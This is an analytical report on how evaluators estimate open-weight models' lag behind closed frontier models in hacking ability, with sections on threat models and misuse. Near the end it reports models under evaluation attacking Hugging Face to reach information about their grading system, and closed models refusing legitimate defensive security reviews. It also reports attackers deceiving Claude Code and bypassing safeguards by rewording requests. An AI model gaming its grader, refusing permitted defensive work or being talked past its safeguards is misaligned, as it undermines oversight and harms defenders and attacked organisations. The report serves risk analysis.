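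CAISI's programming results point more towards inflated scores than a fault in the test setup. CAISI used the same basic agent for SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench and gave models a larger token budget on PortBench. A general fault in the setup would have lowered both scores, yet GLM-5.2 still reached 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, the public test. There could still be a problem that appears only in longer tasks, which CAISI could check for by rerunning PortBench in a harness that Z.ai recommends.

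The evidence on Qwen 3.5 is less conclusive. Other Chinese models did well in Lebovic's scenarios, so his setup probably did not work badly with Chinese models in general. But the small Qwen models of that generation could not complete the evaluation, which a mismatch with the harness could explain as easily as a lack of skill. Rerunning Qwen 3.5 in a harness suited to it would show how much of the gap came from the setup.

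## How scores become "months behind the frontier"

Readers usually see a model's cyber scores reported as a number of months behind the frontier. Evaluators get that number by working out how much earlier closed models reached the open-weight model's level of ability. Estimates published in 2026 put leading Chinese models about 3 to 8 months behind. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and the method of counting.

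### From test results to one ability number

CAISI combines its tests using the same statistical method that it used to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's puzzle score. It is a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In CAISI's notation, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

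When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI starts with a table of each model's result on each task, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points mean tenfold odds, as in chess ratings. For two models that are D points apart,

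odds of the stronger model / odds of the weaker model = 10^(D / 400)

Suppose that the stronger model solves a task half the time, so its odds are 1, and that the other model is 200 points weaker. Then

odds of the weaker model = 1 / 10^(200 / 400) ≈ 0.316

probability = 0.316 / (1 + 0.316) ≈ 24%

The same 200-point gap makes a smaller difference, in percentage points, on very easy or very hard tasks. If the stronger model solves a task 90% of the time, the weaker one solves it 74% of the time. If the stronger model solves it 10% of the time, the weaker one solves it about 3% of the time.

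In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used this scale to measure general capability in five fields. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

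### What a single number leaves out

The formula assumes that one model's advantage over another, measured in odds of success, is the same on every task. CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well, but it can't represent a model that is strong in one kind of attack and weak in another.

Suppose two models each attempt 50 web attacks and 50 browser exploits of equal difficulty. One solves 40 of the web attacks and 10 of the exploits, and the other does the reverse. Both solve 50 tasks in total, so they receive the same ability number, and the formula predicts that each will solve half the tasks of each kind. Yet the first model is a far greater threat to a company exposed mainly through its website.

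CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a milder version of this problem. The table roughly converts the model's percentages on the two current cyber tests into points, treating all the tasks in a test as equally hard.

| Closed model | Lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | Lead over GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 142 points | 64 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 161 points | 227 points |
| Mythos Preview | 276 points | 188 points |

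Averaging the scores into one number hides differences between the tests. GLM-5.2's gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller on hacking puzzles than on exploit development, while its gap to GPT-5.5 was smaller on exploit development. The strongest closed model was Mythos Preview on one test and GPT-5.5 on the other.

The problem is more serious for Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI estimated its ability from ExploitBench alone. The wider margin of error they gave K3 mainly reflects chance variation in a small set of tasks. It doesn't account for K3 being much better or worse at other kinds of hacking, because the formula assumes that ability is the same for all of them.

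The table gives an idea of how large that error could be. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.2 would seem almost 90 points further behind Mythos Preview than on puzzles, but 66 points closer to GPT-5.5. K3's estimate could be wrong by a similar amount in either direction. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network, which supports ranking K3 higher but is little help in estimating its lead.

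### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

The score that goes into the formula can also change between reports. CAISI's own assessment put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report on Kimi K3 put GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, according to The Decoder. Neither government document explains the change.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If both scores have the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI gave for the first, then

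standard error of the difference = √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.3

The observed difference of 3 points is more than twice that, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50.

The scoring rule may have changed. Switching from the average of several attempts to the best attempt could account for 3 points. Epoch AI describes another rule, which gives a model all 16 flags once it achieves arbitrary code execution. That rule probably made no difference here, because GLM-5.2 never reached the highest stage in the Japanese institute's test.

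The two evaluations may also have used different settings. CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench with AutoNudge switched on, which presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops early. Epoch AI found that nudging can change scores on this test, and it uses the better result for each flaw. CAISI also warned that GLM-5.2 might perform differently through a commercial service than on CAISI's own servers. In Japan, changing how the harness handled the model's reasoning raised GLM-5.2's score by 3.5 points, so an ordinary difference in settings could be enough to explain why the two reports' results differ.

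A change in scoring or setup is therefore the most likely explanation, but the published information isn't enough to tell which one changed. CAISI could settle the question by publishing both configurations.

The change from 21.4% to 24.4% equals about 30 points on the ability scale. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about 67 points if both scores come from the joint report, and by about 97 points if GLM-5.2's score comes from CAISI's earlier report.

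### AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and averaged the success rates. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted back to their release dates, rather than reducing each model to one ability number. The repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each task but do not broaden the selection of tasks.

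GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both closed models came out on 5 February, a little over 4 months before GLM-5.2. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier.

The second match is less clear than the first. In *Import AI 465*, Clark places DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so counting from it would give a lag of about 8 months.

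On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI's headline finding is that both open-weight models perform like leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. That is right for GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on this network.

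AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, but it treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Refusals had little effect on either model's results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI dealt with this by repeating the task a few times.

The study compares models at equal token limits, not at equal cost. The open-weight models were much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget could give them more attempts or let them work longer, which might shorten their lag in practice.

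In its internal tests of 2025 models, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new range is shorter, but the two overlap, and the new one is based on only two models. Without the individual results from 2025, outsiders can't tell how much of the change comes from a different mix of models or tests. In December 2026, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI said the gap had "broadly held".

AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models. If tuning would have helped them more than the closed models, their real lag is shorter than AISI's figure.

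### How the choice of tests changes the lag

In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. This figure is often quoted next to AISI's, but it describes general capability. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking accounted for a fifth of the result.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a much shorter lag. By the company's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out around 2 months earlier. CAISI used several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which implied a lag of 8 months.

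*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across many models. The gap between open and closed models appeared almost half as long on public tests as on private ones. The private figure may be too high, according to the paper, because private testers often use outside hosts, some of which serve the models badly.

A model can also be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other fields. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of about 6 months, but similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which implies a lag of just over 4 months. AISI got the same result on its short tasks. Defenders who applied CAISI's general figure to hacking would have overestimated the lag by almost two months.

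### How the counting rule changes the lag

A lag also depends on which closed model the evaluator counts from. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than 8 months counting from GPT-5, but 5 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison model should also have been at the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's general scale and matched its 32% on hacking puzzles. But GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap model, well below OpenAI's best. It came out only about a month before V4 Pro, so measuring the lag from its release would make V4 Pro appear to have almost caught up with the frontier.

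*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date when any closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. By this method, GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind in general capability on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The page cautions that this figure is not the distance to the best closed model at the time. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points when it came out, while Claude Fable 5 had 60.

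In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

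This rule gives an average lag of 4 months. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to 6 months. Under the 5% rule, testing an open-weight model less can make its lag look shorter, because sparse results make its score less certain, and an uncertain score is more likely to come out ahead in a few samples.

The date from which the months are counted back also matters. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scores at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement on 14 August points to January or February, around the release of Opus 4.6. Counting back from 16 October, the date Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for the estimate, points to March or April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

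The later date fits other evidence better. CAISI and AISI had already placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.3 is much better at exploit development than GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. This does not show that the two are equally capable, but if they were, the lag would be less than 5 months, measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

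### Trend lines and unreleased models

An evaluator can also draw a line through the best models' scores over time instead of matching individual models. In CAISI's May chart, the line for leading American models is roughly 8 months ahead of the line for Chinese models. Lines reduce the influence of a single lucky or badly tested model, but they can also hide a sudden advance.

Mythos Preview was such an advance, which Epoch AI estimated in June to be about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. On the old trend, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026, and open-weight models that trailed by 4 to 7 months would have followed between March and June 2027. That forecast would probably have been far too late, because by the autumn of 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was matching the later Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. AISI had cautioned in July that its lag estimate could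 not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that closed models made in the spring.

Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview had a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If the estimate for one widely discussed model is that uncertain, a difference of a month or two between published lags may not reflect a real difference in capability.

Most lag estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The lag is 4 months if measured from the release, but 7 months if measured from when the company finished the model. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that their method understates the gap when companies hold back stronger models.

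The right date depends on the question. Someone comparing the companies' technical progress should count from January. Defenders can't use a model to prepare until they have access to it, so for them the count should start then. Access can come before the general release, as it did with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected defenders.

The table lists the main estimates. For CAISI's figures on GLM-5.2, the lag is the time since the release of the closed model that CAISI considered similar.

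| Source | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, range | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, range | More than 7 |
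| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | GLM-5 | Hacking, time horizon | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, about 15 tests | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, new ranges | 4 to launch, 5 to weights |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |

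Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general capability by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. This differs from the gap between open-weight and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open-weight.

Apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on the range, every estimate of a 2026 model's hacking ability falls between 4 and 7 months behind the frontier. The agreement is reassuring, given how differently the evaluators worked. But several of the estimates are based on the same public tests, and most come from standard setups, so they could share an error.

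Sources also disagree somewhat about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025. Edwards and Emberson found that the lag in general capability was slightly longer, at 4 months compared with an average of 3 between January 2023 and October 2025.

### How a missed gain changes the lag

If testers fail to elicit part of an open-weight model's ability, the number of months this adds to its estimated lag depends on how fast closed models are improving. Suppose the best closed model scores 1,500 points and the closed frontier has been rising by 100 points a month. An open-weight model scores 900 but would have scored 1,100 with better elicitation.

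measured lag = (1,500 − 900) / 100 = 6 months

real lag = (1,500 − 1,100) / 100 = 4 months

The 200 missed points add two months. If the testers missed 200 points for every closed model as well, the whole frontier would appear 200 points too low and the lag would come out right. In general,

error in the lag = (points missed for the open model − points missed for closed models) / points gained by the frontier per month

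The same mistake therefore adds more months when progress is slow. On CAISI's general scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, performing like GPT-5 from August 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 points in April 2026. That rise of about 54 points a month is a rough estimate of a realistic rate. At that rate, 200 missed points would add 3.7 months, while the unexplained 30 points in GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score would equal only about half a month.

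This calculation works for a smooth trend. AISI's method matches the open-weight model to an actual closed model, so the lag changes in jumps. For GLM-5.2, a match with Opus 4.5 gives 6.7 months, a match with Opus 4.6 gives 4.3, and a match with Mythos Preview would give 2.3.

On the short tasks, where GLM-5.2 already matched Opus 4.6, a slightly better setup would probably not have changed the lag, because GLM-5.2 would have had to match Mythos Preview, one of the largest advances AISI had seen. On the range, if a better setup had helped GLM-5.2 keep pace with Opus 4.6 beyond step 11, its lag would have fallen by more than two months.

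## What a wrong estimate does to threat models

Governments and companies build estimates of the lag into their threat models, which set out who might attack, with what tools, against whom and how soon. For a small hospital, the threat might be a criminal group that uses a downloaded AI model to steal patient records within a year. For a defence ministry, it might be a foreign intelligence service with its own experts.

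Tests of open-weight models help threat modelers estimate which tools attackers will have and when. An error in these tests probably matters more to a hospital facing a small criminal group than to a target of an intelligence service, because the intelligence service could often manage without the model and the criminal group might not.

### Preparation time

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a company has 600 weaknesses to repair when a new closed model comes out. It expects an equally capable open-weight model six months later, so it repairs 100 weaknesses a month. The table shows what happens if the estimate is right, two months too short, or two months too long.

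| Actual lag | Weaknesses left when the open-weight model arrives | Pace that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 200 | 150 a month |
| 6 months | 0 | 100 a month |
| 8 months | 0 | 75 a month |

If testers underrate the open-weight model, the company will not have fixed a third of its weaknesses when the model arrives. If they overrate it, the company works a third faster than necessary. Underrating is usually the worse mistake, because a break-in tends to cost more than hurried repairs. But rushed repairs can break working systems, and managers who have heard several false alarms may ignore a real one. The company can limit the harm from an underestimate by fixing its most dangerous weaknesses first.

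A company that waits two months for access to the closed model loses as much time as one that overestimates the lag by two months.

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even when their lag behind the frontier stays the same. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, AISI wrote that the gap had stayed broadly the same but that openly available models had become more capable. In July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, stalled partway through a network without defences. K3.1 Pro could finish an attack on a small network protected by antivirus software. A company that tracked only the lag in months would have missed this increase in capability.

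The next step could be larger. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built. An open-weight model of that standard would arrive between April and July 2027 if it came 4 to 7 months after AISI's announcement of 1 December. A two-month error in either direction widens this to February to September. The dates are rough, because both models came out before the announcement and open-weight models may not repeat such a large jump on the same schedule. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier sometime in 2027.

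Some precautions make sense however long the lag is. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to invest in basic security controls, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. But basic controls don't guarantee protection. K3.1 Pro completed some of its attacks on AISI's Doing Life range, which has these controls.

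### What an average score hides

Evaluators usually report an average over several attempts, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's older simulated company network, once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9^n

The table compares this with a model that succeeds 60% of the time, as one leading American model did in its ten attempts.

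| Attempts | Model with a 10% success rate | Model with a 60% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 27% | 94% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99% |
| 22 | 90% | Over 99% |

The stronger model is six times as likely as the weaker one to succeed in a single attempt, but only about 1.5 times as likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts, and 1.1 times in 22. A threat model based on single attempts would therefore exaggerate how much the gap between the models protects a target from repeated attacks.

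One success in ten attempts is so little data that K3's real success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker would need four attempts for a 90% chance of success at the top of that range, and about 900 at the bottom.

The attempts may not be independent either. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. A model that stopped at step 17 every time would have the same average, but it would never finish, however often the attacker tried. Retrying helps if a model failed because it lost track or made an unlucky choice, but not if it lacks a skill the attack requires.

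An attacker can also try different targets. Suppose a model can always break into one network in ten and never into the others. Repeated attempts on a network it can't break into are useless, but a criminal who tries 22 networks still has about a 90% chance of getting into at least one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cites an analysis that applies this logic to American wastewater plants. Each plant serves a small area, so attacking one by hand is rarely worth a hacker's time, but automation makes it feasible to attack many at once.

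### The price of another attempt

Retrying costs little. A successful run of K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's tests. The model completed the harder version of Doing Life once in ten attempts, and 22 attempts at $42 each would cost about $920. Failed runs may cost more, since a model can keep working until it reaches its token limit. Even so, the total is small compared with what some hackers pay for tools. A Chinese start-up charged about $44,500 to $74,000 for hacking software that at least four groups used, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

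Attackers who use a closed model also risk having their accounts banned by the developer, and would then have to open new ones before trying again. Nobody can ban a person who runs downloaded weights privately. An attacker can then operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender", as Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios.

The largest open-weight models are hard to run privately, however. K3.1 Pro's roughly 3 trillion parameters take up about 3,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each, four times as much as GLM-5.2's. Few criminals own enough hardware to run it. Those who rent access from a hosting company can lose their accounts, although they can look for a less careful host.

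### Alarms on a real network

Unlike AISI's ranges, a real network may have active defenders, who might notice the attacker after a failed attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the defenders shut the attacker out for good after a failure. The chance of ever getting in is then

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If d, the chance that a failed attempt is detected and ends the attack, is 30%, a model with a 10% success rate per attempt gets in 27% of the time, and one with a 60% success rate gets in 83% of the time. Without detection, both would eventually succeed. Good monitoring therefore restores much of the stronger model's advantage and makes single-attempt scores a better guide to the threat.

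Underrating an open-weight model is most dangerous in vulnerability discovery, exploit development and attacks on poorly monitored networks, where a low success rate can be enough because failed attempts are likely to go unnoticed. For example, an attacker can search a private copy of a program for flaws and fail hundreds of times without alerting anyone.

### A weaker model that does not refuse

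The leading American models' scores come from tests without system-level safeguards, which most attackers have to deal with. Take a closed model with a 65% success rate on The Last Ones, about what the best American models achieved, and suppose that safeguards stop a share r of attempts. An attacker does better with K3, at 10%, if

(1 − r) × 65% < 10%

which means that r is above about 85%. That may sound like a lot to ask of safeguards, but a long attack gives them many chances. If they have a 6% chance of blocking each of the 32 steps, and a single block ends the attempt, they stop about 86% of attempts.

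The example overstates how well the safeguards work, because a human operator could reword a request or carry out the blocked step by hand. It still shows that a criminal without special access can get more from the weaker model even when evaluators measure a large gap.

### Documented misuse of Chinese models

Attackers' own choices provide some evidence of this. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek as the main tool for automated attacks. In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek chose targets, found published exploit code and launched attacks without further instructions that Unit 42 could recover. The attacks failed because the targets were not set up in the way the exploits required. In manual attacks, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

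Unit 42 judges that the attack failed by a narrow margin and estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The case shows that an attacker can automate much of an attack with a Chinese model, but not that the model can complete the attack.

The hacker had also tried American tools. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. But the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service rather than running the weights privately. DeepSeek could have filtered the requests or closed the account, so the case is better evidence of the risk from weak safeguards than of the risk from open weights.

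TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development, NDTV reported. The firm had obtained scripts and logs that showed government-linked hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. This does not prove that AI caused the whole increase, and TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model the hackers had used.

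According to TeamT5, hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and has weak safeguards. The firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers. AISI's cost figures fit this account. A long run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a small fraction of one with GLM-5.2, though V4 Pro performed worse on AISI's range. A threat model built around the most capable open-weight model would have focused on K3 and missed the models these hackers were using.

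Another campaign led to actual break-ins. In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code and attackers' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The attackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code, and compromised government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. The report does not separate what each tool contributed. The attackers may have run DeepSeek through Claude Code, which can run other companies' models, as Iozzo's experiment showed.

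The evidence on GLM-5.2 is weaker. Axios reported that within about a week of its release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. These posts show interest in using the model for attacks, but not that anyone has done so. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions, added that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware seen so far were not very good.

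### Documented misuse of American models

Attackers also use closed American models. In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. TeamT5 also found that the group Slime22 had deceived Claude Code about the purpose of the work and used it to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Safeguards do not stop every attacker, so a threat model shouldn't assume that attackers can't use closed models.

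Comparing the number of known cases would be misleading. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and includes only cases with enough detail to study. Nobody can produce a similar count for models that people run privately, so closed models can look more dangerous simply because their developers can see what users do. The counts also cover very different activities, since the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, not break-ins.

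Criminals may also misdescribe their tools. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Anyone who believed the advertisement would have blamed the wrong kind of model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish, which may make attribution even more difficult.

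Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers shifting to industrial-scale use of AI. That is a reason to take all these models seriously, but it doesn't show how much of the activity depends on open weights. The published cases support the modest conclusion that Chinese models already help real attackers work faster and on a larger scale, mostly under human direction.

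### When defenders need an open-weight model

A wrong estimate can also mislead defenders about their own tools. In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an attack's victim from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

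The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attackers' data or the credentials referenced in it left the company. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been evaluating them, and they were looking for information about the automatic grading system. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to the Center for AI Safety.

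AISI's window gives defenders useful preparation time only if they can get the strongest closed models to do the work. Hugging Face found GLM-5.2, which AISI had placed 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, more useful than stronger models that refused. But the task was reading attack records, which doesn't test offensive skill, so the incident is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2's scores were too low.

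Other defenders have had similar trouble. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) reports that Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete a security review of his team's own program, OpenWorker. The team ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in OpenWorker to complete the review. Ng promotes both open models and OpenWorker, so he has an interest in the story, but the refusals are consistent with Hugging Face's account.

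Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations may help defenders who arrange access in advance. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an incident. Choosing one requires accurate test scores, because a company may leave an underrated model out of its emergency plans, or trust an overrated model's analysis even though it misses part of a break-in.

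Lawfare expects open-weight models to be able to carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face soon, citing AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag. It describes AISI's study as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, but AISI had found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Both Opus models came out before the large advances of spring 2026, so the July study supported the forecast less than Lawfare suggests. K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, which is better evidence for the forecast.

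### Open models as a baseline for developers

AI developers write safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. A threshold can be absolute, such as the ability to complete a certain kind of attack without help. Other companies' models then make no difference. But if the threshold depends on what a new model adds to the tools attackers already have, the developer also needs an estimate of the best open-weight model:

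added capability = capability of the new model − capability of the best available open-weight model

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if a new model adds more than 10 tasks out of 100, and the new model can solve 60. These figures are invented.

| Error in testing the open-weight model | Measured | Attainable | Apparent addition | Real addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | 40 | 55 | 20 | 5 |
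| Leaked test material | 55 | 40 | 5 | 20 |

Under such a rule, a developer that underrated open-weight models because of poor elicitation would add safeguards the framework did not require, and these might block defenders. If it overrated them because of leaked test material, it would release its own model without safeguards the framework required.

OpenAI made a partial comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Because it did not retrain the Chinese models it tested on biology, that comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add, erring on the side of caution. The hacking comparison included no Chinese models, so it could not show what gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available to attackers.

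Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a limit that depends on what other models can do, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If that means the frontier of open-weight models, the margin was small, because K3.1 Pro scored only 4.7 percentage points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in Moonshot's own exploit test. If the test overrated DeepSeek's model by five points relative to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot broke its rule without knowing it. If the frontier includes closed models, the rule allows Moonshot to release much more capable models. Outside evaluators could check whether K3.1 Pro met the narrower version of the rule by giving it and DeepSeek's model the same private exploit-development tasks.

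## What the scores are used to argue about export controls

In the second half of July 2026, people used tests of one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, to argue for different policies. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, cited the model's near-frontier results on general benchmarks as a reason not to regulate American AI. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model was far behind American ones in hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated that result as proof of US leadership, and Shen wrote that it challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), cited the same test while arguing for tighter controls on chips.

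Debate over "export controls" often conflates four policies: limits on selling chips to China, limits on exporting American models, action against Chinese companies that copy those models, and limits on using Chinese models in the United States. Cyber scores are relevant to each policy in a different way.

### Where the four policies stand

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets a workaround in which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or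 Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American-owned one. Bills that would tighten the limits, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, were pending in August, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US government directive restricting exports, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, MeriTalk reported. The directive had banned use by foreign nationals even inside the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Export law treats some access of that kind as a "deemed export". A company could therefore break the rules by letting a foreign employee use the model, or by letting its software send that employee's requests to the model, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained.

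Distillation (training on another model's outputs) is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, and two House committees opened an inquiry the following week, MeriTalk reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in the summer. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In November, the House committees were still recommending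 ways to make distillation costly.

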